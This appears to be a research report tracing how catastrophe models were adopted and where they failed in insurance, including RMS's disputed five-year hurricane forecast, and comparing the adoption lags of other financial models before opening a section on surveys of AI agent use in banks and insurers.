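Having only a few vendors probably made the models easier to adopt. Small insurers could use a standard model through a broker, and a regulator could examine one model on behalf of many companies. Catastrophe bonds may have benefited most, since their investors relied most heavily on the models.

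The size of this effect is unclear, and the models could spread without a single standard. Most reinsurers were probably using models by the late 1990s, even though their quotes for the same contract could still differ widely. The best evidence that common models help the market comes from fieldwork between 2009 and 2012. By then, virtually every insurer and reinsurer used some model, according to Guy Carpenter (2011), so the fieldwork shows how common models helped companies trade but not why companies first adopted them. Being able to buy a ready-made model may have influenced adoption more than the small number of models on offer.

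### What happens when insurers share an error?

Insurers that share a model are more likely to all be wrong at once. Suppose ten insurers each have a 20% chance of relying on a model that badly underestimates some type of storm. On average two of them will be wrong, whether or not they share a model. But the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million, if they use separate models with independent errors, and 1 in 5 if they all use the same one.

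Real models fall between these extremes, because they share data and scientific theories. If the errors of k models each have standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the models' average has standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With a correlation of 0.5, averaging two models reduces the typical error by 13%, averaging seven reduces it by 24%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%.

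Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and J. Doyne Farmer simulated an insurance market in which companies had access to one to four models. Cundy reports that with four models instead of one, uninsured risk halved, insurers and reinsurers had 50% more capital, and 20% more insurers survived. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, including how much the models' errors differ, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the arithmetic above.

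Supervisors share the concern. According to The Royal Gazette, the Bermuda Monetary Authority has warned that vendor models could harm the whole industry's capital if they underestimate losses. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority includes models from outside the dominant vendors in its stress tests.

Underwriters with local knowledge can sometimes catch a model's mistakes, but changes in the reinsurance market have made this harder. Paula Jarzabkowski, one of the researchers behind the fieldwork, told Carrier Management in 2015 that large insurers had begun to bundle risks from many countries into one contract. The Australian insurer QBE placed 80% of its global programmes with three reinsurers. A reinsurer that takes a bundle may have to rely on models for places where it has never done business, while the regional reinsurers that know those places never get to quote.

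More models would reduce the danger of shared errors, but they could give insurers more estimates to choose from in a rate filing. Removing six of Florida's seven models would eliminate all measured disagreement without improving knowledge of hurricanes. Blending the models, as Heitfield suggests, would avoid some of this conflict. An insurer with estimates of $700, $900 and $1,200 would have to file the average, $933, instead of picking $1,200. If the highest estimate were $300 too high, the error would add only $100 to the filing.

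## What went wrong once insurers depended on the models?

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 were the first severe test of catastrophe models since most reinsurers began relying on them, and in many places the modelled losses were much too low. RMS raised its estimates in 2006, using a forecast of hurricane activity for the next five years. Losses over those five years were far below the forecast. Insurers kept using models throughout, but they changed which ones they used and how much they trusted them.

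### Bad addresses, costly repairs and flooded houses

Four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004 and damaged about one in five of its homes. Katrina, Rita and Wilma followed in 2005. Insured losses from disasters reached a record $48bn in 2004 and $83bn in 2005, according to Insurance Journal (2006). In some of the coastal counties the storms struck, the models underestimated losses by roughly 30% to 60%. An insurer with $100m of claims in such a county would have had modelled losses of only $40m to $70m, and might have bought too little reinsurance.

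Insurers could check a model's damage estimates and their own property data by running a storm's recorded winds through the model and comparing the result with actual claims. Staff of the reinsurer Tokio Millennium Re concluded in StrategicRisk that the vendors' models had underestimated the 2004 losses across the industry.

The vendors put much of the blame on their clients' data. Paul VanderMarck of RMS said after Katrina that insurers' records were "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded", as Canadian Underwriter (2005) reported. AIR Worldwide found that many policies covering several buildings gave only one address, typically the head office. Kozlowski and Mathewson had described the same fault about ten years earlier. Vendors had an interest in this explanation, but the broker Guy Carpenter also found serious gaps in the data. Clark has suggested that the gaps persist for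 commercial property because recording higher values raises the modelled losses and probably the premium too.

The models also understated repair costs. After a large storm, builders and materials become scarce and prices rise, which modellers call demand surge. Suppose two storms each cause $5bn of damage at normal prices, and that repair costs rise by 5% after $5bn of damage but by 15% after $10bn. A model that treats the storms separately gives a total of $10.5bn, while one that combines them gives $11.5bn. In mid-2005 one vendor let its users combine storms. Most of the industry chose to do so, and the vendor later removed the option to treat them separately, according to Guy Carpenter (2014).

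Katrina added a third problem, flooding. Insurance Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025) reports that the models overestimated the strength of the New Orleans levees and did not fully account for storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane drives ashore. Many of the flooded buildings were insured against wind but not flood. Guy Carpenter's *Hurricane Seasons That Changed The Industry* (2014) describes how insurers often had to pay flood claims on wind policies anyway. So a model that estimated the wind damage correctly could still have been wrong about what the insurer would pay.

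A later study by the broker JLT Re suggests that these errors were part of a pattern. According to Lerner's *Gaps in catastrophe risk modeling point to path forward*, the study covered about 15 catastrophes since 2004 and found that early estimates were systematically too low for large, complex losses. The models did fairly well on windstorms with moderate losses, but reinsurers pay mainly for large losses.

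### Why RMS replaced history with a forecast

Until 2005, vendors based the hurricane rates in their models on the average since about 1900. But the Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995. Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007), in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*, set out RMS's case for switching to a five-year forecast. Hurricanes had struck the United States an average of 1.2 times a year from 1970 to 1994, and 2.2 times a year over the next 12 years. RMS chose five years because that covers roughly one cycle of El Niño, a Pacific climate pattern that affects Atlantic hurricanes, and because most insurance business plans extend no further.

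A short record of recent hurricanes would be a better guide than the long record, but only if the recent activity was a lasting change and not chance. *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers* gives a long-term average of 1.72 landfalls a year, with a standard error of 0.13. If the climate of the previous 11 years continued, that average would be 0.56 too low, and its typical error would be √(0.13² + 0.56²), or 0.57. An average of those 11 years alone would be about 2.28, with a standard error of √(2.28/11), or 0.46.

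In October 2005 RMS asked four hurricane and climate scientists, James Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Thomas Knutson and Mark Saunders, how many hurricanes to expect in the Atlantic, the United States and the Caribbean over the next five years, and how long the high activity would last. It used expert elicitation, a method for turning specialists' opinions into numbers when data are scarce. As Lonfat and colleagues describe it, a neutral organiser sends out the evidence in advance, and the experts agree on what each question means before discussing their answers. The aim is to record the range of informed opinion, so the experts do not have to agree on one model.

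*Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) gives a less orderly account of the meeting, held in a Bermuda hotel. The scientists produced four estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS averaged them. The expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States rose from 0.63 a year to 0.90, or about one extra storm every four years. Elsner wanted to discuss where the storms would land, because his research suggested a shift from Florida towards the Carolinas, but the organiser said there was no time. "We were just winging it," Elsner told St. John. Emanuel also came to doubt the exercise, while Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

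RMS's chief researcher, Robert Muir-Wood, said all four scientists had agreed that the risk was above the long-term average (Insurance Journal, *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent*, 2006). That is consistent with St. John's account. The scientists agreed that the risk had risen, but insurers needed to know by how much.

The forecast raised estimated losses by between 21% and 40% along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. RMS announced an average rise of 40% in the Gulf, Florida and the Southeast, and 25% to 30% further north. The new version of the model also included other changes based on claims from 2004 and 2005. Morgan Stanley analyst William Wilt expected this version to raise loss estimates by about 40% for home insurers and 75% for business insurers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New RMS Models Could Send Prices Skyward* (2006). Jensen's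 *Understanding the Patterns & Complexity of U.S. Hurricane Model Changes* (2012) says the vendors' improvements in 2006 and 2007 were mainly to the damage estimates. The forecast accounts for only part of the increase, though it caused most of the controversy.

### An $82bn shortfall before any regulator had approved the model

The industry was already using the new model's numbers before RMS released it in May 2006. The rating agency A.M. Best adopted the five-year view in December 2005 and used the new model to test whether each insurer could survive two 1-in-100-year hurricanes in succession. RMS had calculated that the model raised the expected cost of a major hurricane by $55bn. Under A.M. Best's test, insurers as a whole would have needed another $82bn of capital, according to St. John.

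The $82bn shortfall came from putting a new storm frequency into a demanding test, not from actual losses. But it was almost as large as the insured losses of 2005, the worst year on record, and an insurer that ignored it risked a lower rating.

By January 2006 at least half a dozen reinsurers were using the new numbers to set prices. State Farm added $1.5bn to its estimate of potential hurricane losses and had to buy more reinsurance from its parent company, which led to a 47% rate increase for its Florida customers. Allstate raised the loss estimates from its long-term model by 41%, and mentioned the adjustment only briefly in a 4,000-page request for a 22% rate increase. Reinsurance would have become more expensive after Katrina anyway, so it is unclear how much of these increases came from the forecast.

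RMS's competitors, AIR and EQECAT, had doubts, but both released five-year versions of their models in 2006. Clark, who then ran AIR, urged A.M. Best not to require a model that nobody had tested, and AIR told its clients that the long-term version was still the most credible. In *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk*, AIR later described the pressure on vendors to respond to the two bad seasons as "palpable".

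Florida's commission, which must accept a model before insurers can use it to set household premiums, had no power over reinsurers or rating agencies. RMS submitted the five-year model for review but withdrew it in 2007, after learning that the reviewers planned to reject it. In a draft report, the reviewers wrote that the change failed tests of credibility and bias, and asked how RMS had chosen its scientists and why there were so few. Hemant Shah, who ran RMS, replied that Florida was suppressing a credible view of the risk to keep prices affordable.

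Several coastal states later banned such models from rate filings. South Carolina's 2014 rule allows only long-term models. It excludes short-term and medium-term forecasts, and models based on past years when the Atlantic was warm. AIR had introduced a warm-year model in 2007, when it gave up five-year forecasting.

Despite the bans, the forecasts could still affect household premiums, because a reinsurer could use a five-year model to set its price and the insurer could try to recover that cost from its customers. The dispute did not turn regulators against catastrophe models in general. Tran explains in *Updated Hurricane Models* that in June 2006 Massachusetts allowed its insurer of last resort to set rates with the latest long-term models. Tran wanted regulators to accept forward-looking models too, once they had a way to inspect them.

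### What happened from 2006 to 2010

The table compares the long-term average, RMS's original forecast and the actual record over five years. The storm forecasts come from St. John. The loss figures come from a report by Clark's consulting firm, which Artemis summarised, and are based on an assumed long-term average of $10bn a year.

| 2006 to 2010, United States | Long-term average | RMS forecast | Actual |
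|---|---|---|---|
| Major hurricanes making landfall | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| All hurricanes making landfall | 8.5 | At least 11 | 4 |
| Insured losses | $50bn | $67.2bn | $15.2bn |

RMS's loss forecast includes a downward revision it made in 2009. The other two vendors' forecasts were also far too high, at $60.4bn for AIR and $68.2bn for EQECAT. RMS's forecast was $52bn too high, but the old method, the long-term average, would still have been $35bn too high, so the switch to a forecast accounts for only a third of the error.

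RMS said that Clark had misunderstood the model. It told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that the model was designed to estimate an average over many five-year periods, not to predict the number of hurricanes in one of them. This defence has some support, because five years without a major hurricane striking were unlikely even at the historical rate. If major hurricanes strike independently, the chance of none in five years is exp(−4.5), or 1.1%, at RMS's rate, and exp(−3.15), or 4.3%, at the historical rate. The result therefore favours the historical rate by about 4 to 1. WeatherWatch's *2010 Atlantic hurricanes* cites a finding that these were the first five years since 1878 without a hurricane landfall on the Florida peninsula or the East Coast.

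But the same defence would work for almost any forecast. If the historical rate of 0.63 is correct, it would take about 65 years of storms, on average, to accumulate 20-to-1 evidence for it over 0.90. RMS planned to review its forecast every year, so no version would be in use long enough to be tested this way. Insurers had to rely on evidence about how RMS had produced the number to decide whether to trust it.

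EQECAT made a weaker argument. Its development chief, David Smith, pointed out that hurricane losses averaged about $3bn a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15bn a year from 2004 to 2010, slightly above the models' $12bn to $13bn. This shows how volatile the losses are, but the longer period includes the storms that prompted the vendors to raise their estimates, so those storms cannot also count as evidence that the estimates were right.

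RMS scientists also had some evidence from past data. In *Estimating rates of land falling US hurricanes on a 5-year timescale*, Coughlin, Turner and colleagues (2010) tested forecasting methods on such data and reported that simple statistical models could significantly improve five-year estimates. This kind of test is useful, but researchers who already know the past can unintentionally choose methods that suit it.

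Under a new procedure in October 2008, RMS gave seven experts 30 tiddlywinks each to distribute among 39 climate models according to how much they trusted each one. Their choices lowered the expected number of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. Roger Pielke, one of the seven, later replaced the experts with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. If he is right, the estimate depended mostly on which models RMS had listed and very little on the experts' judgment.

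The lower forecast had much less effect on prices than the higher one. RMS disclosed the figures to clients in April 2009, too late to affect many of that year's reinsurance contracts. A broker at Towers Watson told St. John that many underwriters had quickly adopted the five-year view when it raised estimates but disregarded the reduction. By late 2010 RMS had removed the expert panel from its method.

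### Risks that nobody had modelled

In 2011, floods in Thailand covered industrial estates where Japanese car and electronics companies had factories. The floods cost insurers more than $10bn, and no major vendor sold a model of Thai floods at the time. A reinsurer that adds up its modelled losses country by country counts an unmodelled risk as zero unless someone remembers to add a figure by hand. Anyone who sees only the total may think it is complete.

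A model can also cover a type of disaster but omit its most important feature. In the same year, an earthquake struck Christchurch, New Zealand, on a previously unknown fault, and the city's damp soil behaved like a liquid. BRINK's *How To Avoid a Catastrophe Model Failure* cites this earthquake and Hurricane Sandy, which flooded underground garages and electrical equipment in New York in 2012, when the models had not allowed for valuable property below ground.

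More accurate address data would not have fixed either problem, though vendors can add missing features to their models after a disaster reveals them. Storm surge, for example, is now a standard part of hurricane models. But Hurricane Helene caused severe inland flooding in 2024, and the insurance broker Jencap said traditional models had concentrated on the coast.

### The 2011 hurricane update

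In February 2011 RMS released a new version of its hurricane model, which treated storm surge differently and used a higher rate of hurricanes to reflect warm seas. Suppose an insurer has bought reinsurance up to its 1-in-100-year loss of $1bn. If an update raises that modelled loss by 30%, the insurer is $300m short of cover, even though it has sold no new policies.

According to Guy Carpenter, many insurers were uncomfortable with the size of the changes and with RMS's assumptions about how much flood damage they would have to pay for under wind policies. Some could not switch to another model because they had built their monitoring and pricing systems around RMS's results. Reinsurers had to explain to the rating agencies how the changes affected their capital.

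Reinsurance prices fell by 6% to 10% in the first three months of 2011. From April to July, reinsurers generally reported increases of 5% to 10%. Guy Carpenter lists the update as one cause, but disasters elsewhere in the world were also very costly that year, and many reinsurers had not yet fully included the new version in their prices. Most had done so by January 2012, and prices then depended more on how much capital reinsurers were willing to risk than on the update.

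RMS's competitors took advantage of the complaints. AIR's chief executive said that a robust model "should not require dramatic updates". Before 2011, sellers of catastrophe bonds had often used RMS's results in the documents they gave investors. After the update, new bonds covering American hurricanes no longer used RMS's results, and AIR took over the business. The bonds still needed a modelled probability of loss, so their sellers changed vendors but continued to use catastrophe models.

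### How much skill did the models have?

Catastrophe bonds allow a broader test, because each one has a published probability that a disaster will cost investors money. *Employing Finance in Pursuit of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Etzion, Kypraios and Forgues, 2019) covers 612 sections of bonds issued up to March 2016. Only ten had lost money, and four of those losses came from the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers.

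They measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the bond pays out to the insurer and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. To find out whether 0.01, the score for 546 forecasts, was good or bad, they compared it with the score from giving every bond the same probability, which they put at 0.009:

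Skill = 1 − 0.01/0.009 = −0.11

A negative number means the models did worse than the constant probability. Etzion and colleagues concluded that the forecasts were no better than guesswork and tended to overstate the risk, especially for the riskiest bonds.

The result is fragile. The paper derives 0.009 from six natural disaster losses in 546 forecasts, but 6/546 is 0.011, which would make the skill score slightly positive, at about 0.09. 5/546 is 0.009, so the paper may have left out the earliest bond, which had no published probability. There are too few losses to tell whether the models had a little skill or none. The comparison also favors the constant probability, because nobody could have known the right constant in advance. And the forecasts are not independent, since one hurricane in Miami could trigger many bonds.

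The models underestimated losses in 2004 and 2005 but overestimated the risk to bonds. Both can be true because the test on losses measures how much damage a storm does once it has struck, while the test on bonds depends heavily on how often severe storms strike. A model could easily predict too little damage per storm and, over a short and lucky period, too many severe storms.

Vendors reported wide margins of error. Etzion and colleagues reproduce figures from RMS's 2008 documents for Florida, which put the 1-in-100-year loss at $44bn, with a range of $25bn to $67bn. A 40% increase in the central figure, to $62bn, would still fall within that range. But premiums and capital tests are based on a single number, so a revision within the model's margin of error could still force an insurer to find more money.

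Weinkle (2013) argues in *The Prediction Racket* that because nobody can judge the models' scientific quality, they serve in rate-setting only as political tools. Weinkle and Pielke developed the argument in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*. Underwriters welcomed the higher forecast and ignored the lower one, which supports this view, as does Florida politicians' interest in low premiums. But the models aren't only political tools, because running a storm's recorded winds through a model tests part of it. Those tests led vendors to change their damage estimates after 2005.

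### Why insurers kept using them

Andrew made eleven insurers insolvent in 1992. The storms of 2004 and 2005 cost several times as much, but no comparable wave of insolvencies followed. The models probably helped, because insurers had responded to them by buying more reinsurance and limiting their business on the coast. Even an estimate that was 40% too low was more useful than the belief that no hurricane could cost more than $7bn. But premiums and deductibles had also risen since Andrew, Florida had tightened its building codes, and the state's own catastrophe fund covered so much of the loss that it ran short of money for the first time.

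Matthias Weber, a Swiss Re executive, told a conference in October 2005 that the low estimates had led people to say "the models aren't reliable and we shouldn't use them". There is little sign that many companies stopped using them. The value of outstanding catastrophe bonds rose by 21% during 2005 to $4.9bn, according to Canadian Underwriter's *US storms cause “unprecedented” market activity, Guy Carpenter*. It reached $33bn by the end of 2017. But investors demanded higher returns after Katrina, even though the modelled losses on new bonds stayed much the same.

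Insurers changed how they used the models. After 2005 many checked their property records and rewrote their policies to exclude flood damage. After the 2011 update more of them used the long-term view of hurricanes, averaged several vendors' results or adjusted a vendor's assumptions. RMS promised its clients more control and "no surprises" in future. Most of these measures were voluntary. PropertyCasualty360 reported that in October 2007 modellers and insurers had told state regulators they did not need more regulation.

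Some users kept using the forecast even after it failed. Murnane (2012) wrote in *Variability in Atlantic hurricanes* that reinsurers often still preferred models that assumed above-average hurricane activity. A cautious reinsurer has good reason to prefer these models, since a high estimate supports a high price and an estimate that is too low could ruin the company.

The models' failures led to more models and more checks, and overall use kept growing. When a modelling company lost clients or had to withdraw a product, the business went mostly to another model. By 2005, even an insurer that distrusted the models could not easily have stopped using them, because rating agencies, reinsurers and bond investors all expected modelled losses, and the old rules of thumb had failed even more badly. The outcome might have been different if the same errors had come to light in 1990, when AIR had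 only a few dozen clients and most insurers still had another method they trusted.

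## Did other model classes enter regulated finance at a similar pace?

Four other model classes went through similar stages: credit scores in American mortgage lending, value-at-risk in banks, market-consistent valuation in British life insurance, and banks' own models of operational risk. Most gained official recognition within 5 to 14 years of the first usable version, but market-consistent valuation took more than 25 years. These figures depend heavily on which early version counts as the first usable one.

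### How two mortgage buyers made credit scores standard

A credit score predicts how likely a person is to default, based on their borrowing record. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, began selling lenders custom scoring systems in the late 1950s. According to Capital One's *When did credit scores start?*, it introduced a general-purpose score in 1989. Card issuers and car lenders used such scores well before mortgage lenders did.

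Many American lenders sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government set up to keep money flowing into housing. Both had extensive rules about which loans they would buy. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how mortgage brokers got around these rules. Brokers compiled each applicant's credit report from several bureaus and could "fix" entries by hand, but they could not change a credit score because it came directly from a bureau.

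Freddie Mac spent the early 1990s studying how its mortgages had performed. In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, one of its executives says this research showed how well general-purpose credit scores predicted default. On 11 July 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to lenders recommending the scores, with 660 as a rough minimum for a prime loan. Borrowers who scored below 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those who scored above 660.

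Fannie Mae adopted the same threshold by October. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that Fannie Mae had no choice, because it was being offered loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* pointed out that lenders had no real alternative either. Bhide (2017) argues that American rules pushed lenders towards credit scores, and that this helped the country turn far more of its mortgages into securities than Europe did.

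Freddie Mac also included the scores in Loan Prospector, an automated underwriting system that it released in 1995. For most loans the system returned either "accept" or "caution", and a caution sent the loan to a human underwriter. Fannie Mae released a similar system. The spread of these two systems is much better documented than that of catastrophe models. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that the two systems handled less than a quarter of eligible loans in early 1997 and just over 60% in 2001.

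Lenders had several reasons to wait. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, the systems did not connect well with lenders' other software, and neither mortgage buyer accepted the other's decisions. Use rose sharply in 1998, when a refinancing boom greatly increased applications. Freddie Mac had expected use to level off at 80% to 85%. The 60% figure probably understates automation, though, because both buyers let some large lenders use other systems.

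Automation saved only about four days per loan. Loan Prospector's new lending rules had a larger effect. The system approved some borrowers whose debt payments took up 72% of their income, while human underwriters usually stopped at 36%. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared its first users with lenders that had chosen Fannie Mae's system, which at first only automated the old rules. Loan Prospector raised the share of loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 22%. House prices rose faster where its first users had a larger market share. Prices in different counties also moved more closely together when their lenders used the same system, which is a form of model dependence.

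The 660 threshold also defined a group of borrowers below it. Poon argues that lenders used scores to sort these people by risk and sell them more expensive loans instead of turning them away, and that subprime lending grew out of this. Defaults on subprime loans set off the financial crisis in 2007, but lenders kept using the scores. For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a single model, Classic FICO. According to *Credit Scores*, their regulator, FHFA, has now told them to let lenders choose a competing score instead, on an interim basis.

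### Value-at-risk, a model that regulators could test

Value-at-risk is the trading loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in 100. It is the banking counterpart of the probable maximum loss. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) traces the measure's origins to capital requirements that the New York Stock Exchange imposed on its members in 1922. A 1945 article about a portfolio of ten bonds may contain the first published value-at-risk measure. Kenneth Garbade of Bankers Trust described a sophisticated version to the bank's clients in 1986, but it attracted little attention. JP Morgan built a system covering the whole bank in the late 1980s. In a 1993 survey of 80 derivatives dealers, 30% used value-at-risk to support limits on their trading.

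Several organisations then announced large trading losses. The oil company Showa Shell lost $1.05bn, a subsidiary of the German company Metallgesellschaft lost $1.3bn and California's Orange County lost $1.7bn. In February 1995 one trader's unauthorised bets cost Barings, a British bank founded in 1762, $1.4bn and destroyed it.

JP Morgan's clients asked to buy its system after a demonstration in 1993. The bank did not want to sell software, so in October 1994 it gave away the method and the market data needed to use it under the name RiskMetrics. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), there was little standardisation at the time, and RiskMetrics became the benchmark.

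The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed its own formula for trading risk in April 1993. Banks objected that the formula was cruder than the models they already had. Two years later the committee agreed to let them use those models to calculate their required capital, a change that *Landmark development* calls "an important watershed". The committee adopted the rule in 1996, and it took effect in 1998.

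*Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (Hendricks and Hirtle, 1997) explains how a bank uses its own model to calculate the capital it must hold against market risk. The bank estimates the loss that it should exceed in only 1 of every 100 ten-day periods, averages the estimates over 60 trading days and multiplies by three. If the average is $20m, the bank must hold $60m. Some banks argued that their models were too precise to need a multiplier. The Basel Committee replied that capital also had to cover losses that build up over a long period of bad markets.

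Under the rule, supervisors count the days each year on which the bank lost more than its one-day value-at-risk. Five or more such days in 250 raise the multiplier, up to a maximum of four. If days are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of failing this test, and a model whose value-at-risk is exceeded three times as often as it should be has an 87% chance. Catastrophe models take much longer to test, since it could take decades of storms to choose between two hurricane rates. This difference may help explain why supervisors worldwide accepted value-at-risk models within a few years, while American states still disagree about catastrophe models.

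But the test counts how often losses exceed the limit, not how large they are. Two banks can each have a value-at-risk of $20m, even if one would typically lose $22m on its worst days and the other $200m. During the financial crisis, some banks' trading losses far exceeded what their models had implied. In January 2016 the Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Banks can still use their own models to calculate it if supervisors approve.

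### Equitable Life and the price of a guarantee

In the 1970s and 1980s, British life insurers sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into an income for life. A policy might promise £10 a year for each £100 saved when the market rate was well above £15, so insurers set little aside for the guarantee. Then interest rates fell and people lived longer than expected. If the market rate fell to £8, an insurer would need £125 to pay the promised £10 a year, £25 more than the customer had saved.

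Actuaries traditionally valued such policies using one cautious set of assumptions. If they assumed a future market rate of £11, the guarantee appeared to cost nothing. Market-consistent valuation instead averages the cost over many simulated futures, which modellers adjust to match the prices of options and other traded investments. Suppose the market rate is £14 in half of these futures and £8 in the other half. The average rate is still £11, but the guarantee costs £25 in the £8 futures, or £12.50 on average before discounting.

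*Model migration and rough edges* (Van der Heide, 2019) draws on interviews with 43 people about how option pricing reached insurers. By the late 1970s some actuaries had noticed that the guarantees resembled options, but they found option-pricing models impractical. A younger group later promoted the approach and met fierce resistance. One actuary recalled colleagues objecting that the new method implied everything they were doing was wrong.

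The insurer Equitable Life closed to new business in 2000 after losing a court case over its guarantees. Its policyholders lost an estimated £4.1bn, and official inquiries criticised the actuarial profession's standards. From the mid-2000s the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, required insurers to use market-consistent models. Van der Heide thinks actuaries would probably have borrowed something from financial economics even without the Equitable Life scandal. European and accounting rules were already moving in the same direction.

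The method was supposed to replace actuaries' judgement with market prices, but some pension promises extend 60 or 70 years and few investments last that long. Solvency II therefore typically uses market interest rates for only the first 20 years, then moves towards a fixed long-run rate that many of van der Heide's interviewees considered too high. A promise to pay €100 in 50 years is valued at €37 today at 2% interest, but only €23 at 3%. Some interviewees said regulators had chosen this approach to help large insurers in continental Europe.

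### The models that regulators accepted and then withdrew

Operational risk is the risk of loss from events such as fraud, mistakes and failed systems. The losses from unauthorised trading at Barings are an example. A few large banks began modelling operational risk in the 1990s. In 2004 the Basel Committee's new capital rules, Basel II, let banks calculate their capital for it with their own models if supervisors approved.

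Many of these models worked much like a catastrophe model. They simulated the number and size of a year's losses many times and found the loss with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. This is a 1-in-1,000-year loss, but the rules required only five years of a bank's own data. Banks filled the gap with other banks' losses and imagined scenarios, so two similar banks could get very different results.

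The Basel Committee proposed abolishing this use of the models in March 2016 and confirmed the decision in December 2017. It replaced them with a formula based mainly on a bank's income and past losses. The committee objected mainly that the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare, not that they had missed a particular disaster. The decision ended recognised use of the models, but banks could still use them internally.

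### How long recognition took

The table measures time from the first version of each model that firms other than its maker could use or copy. It includes two dates for catastrophe models because Florida's experience alone would make their uptake look faster than it was.

| Model class | First version | Event before wide use | Recognised | Years from first version | Years from event | Later failure or reversal |
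|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe models, Florida hurricane rates | 1987 | Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | 1995 | 8 | 3 | Losses underestimated, 2004–05 |
| Catastrophe models, California wildfire rates | Early 2000s | Wildfires, 2017 | 2024 | Just over 20 | 7 | None so far |
| Credit scores, US mortgages | 1989 | Freddie Mac's letter, 1995 | 1995 | 6 | 0 | Subprime defaults, 2007 |
| Value-at-risk, banks | 1986 | Trading losses, 1993–95 | 1996 | 10 | 1 to 3 | Replaced by expected shortfall, 2016 |
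| Market-consistent valuation, UK life insurers | Late 1970s | Equitable Life, 2000 | Mid-2000s | About 27 | About 5 | Compromise on interest rates, 2016 |
| Operational-risk models, banks | 1990s | Basel II, 2004 | 2004 | 5 to 14 | 0 | Withdrawn, 2017 |

The average lag for the five classes is about 12 years, using Florida's lag for catastrophe models and the midpoint of each range for uncertain dates. If lags follow an exponential distribution, as in the earlier calculation from a single case, the 90% confidence interval for the average is about 7 to 31 years. This interval is too narrow because the cases are not independent. The Basel Committee made two of the five decisions, and its experience with value-at-risk probably made it more willing to accept operational-risk models.

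The starting dates are also debatable. Value-at-risk took 2 years if we count from RiskMetrics and 51 from the 1945 article. Credit scores took more than 35 years from Fair Isaac's first custom systems. The late-1970s starting date for market-consistent valuation is when actuaries first discussed the idea, long before anyone sold insurers a working model.

The lags from the event are much shorter, at 0 to 7 years, but we chose those events knowing what followed. If we counted the lag for value-at-risk from the 1987 stock market crash, it would be 9 years.

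### Disasters, dominant buyers and cheaper computing

Catastrophe models and market-consistent valuation each clearly came into wide use after a disaster. The evidence for that sequence is weaker for value-at-risk, since nearly a third of the dealers surveyed in 1993 were already using it, before most of the famous losses. Those losses probably increased interest in RiskMetrics.

Credit scores and operational-risk models did not need a disaster to be adopted. Freddie Mac's letter changed the official standard for mortgages within months, because Fannie Mae had to follow. Basel II gave banks a reason to build operational-risk models that many would not otherwise have needed. But a dominant buyer could not make lenders automate quickly. Two years after Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, most eligible loans still did not go through either its system or Fannie Mae's.

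The use of automated underwriting jumped in 1998 because the refinancing boom brought more applications than human underwriters could handle. A tool that saves labour can therefore spread suddenly without a shock event that discredits the people doing the work.

Cheaper computing and data made all these models possible but do not explain when they came into wide use. Holton writes that by 1990 a single processor could easily run portfolio calculations proposed in 1959, yet the Basel Committee did not accept banks' models until the mid-1990s. RiskMetrics is the closest to an exception, because it gave banks free data they would otherwise have had to collect.

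### The models missing from the table

Every class in the table eventually gained official recognition, including the operational-risk models that regulators later withdrew. The table omits tools that never gained it, and mortgage lending alone had several. In 1993 the lender Countrywide introduced an early AI system that imitated the decisions of expert underwriters. By the mid-1990s, according to Poon, such systems had largely lost out to statistical scoring or begun to incorporate it. Fair Isaac's plan for a specialised mortgage score also failed, because it relied on reports that brokers could edit. A forecaster in 1993 could have correctly predicted that lenders would automate underwriting and still chosen the wrong technology.

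Leaving out classes that hadn't gained recognition makes recognition look faster than it was. If waiting times are exponentially distributed, the best estimate of the average wait is the total years waited by all classes, recognised or not, divided by the number recognised. The five recognised classes waited about 60 years in total, which gives an average of about 12 years. Including one more class that had waited 20 years without recognition would raise the estimate to (60 + 20)/5, or 16 years, and including five would raise it to (60 + 100)/5, or 32 years.

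## How far have AI agents entered banks and insurers?

Most financial firms that answer surveys about AI agents now say they have some, but few let agents approve claims, make trades or send payments. The adoption of automated mortgage underwriting in the 1990s was easier to measure because Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems recorded each loan they handled. The main evidence for agents comes from surveys, in which the share of firms that say they have them ranges from under a quarter to 80%.

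### What three surveys counted

The broadest evidence comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, 352 financial firms from around the world answered its industry questionnaire. They included 203 fintechs, newer companies that deliver financial services mainly through software, and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. The Centre found that 52% of the firms had adopted agents at some level, but more than half of these adopters were still running pilots. Only 82 firms, or 23% of all respondents, had moved beyond pilots.

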